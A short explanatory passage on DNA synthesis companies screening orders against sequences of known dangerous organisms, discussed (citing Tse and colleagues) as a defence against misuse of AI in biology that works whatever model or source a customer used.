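A DNA synthesis company can compare an order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms before making it. Tse and colleagues mention making such checks mandatory as a way for society to protect itself against misuse of AI in biology. The check works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. If it found a match, the company could refuse the order and give the police the customer's name and delivery address, but the check would not show a developer that its model had been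 involved.
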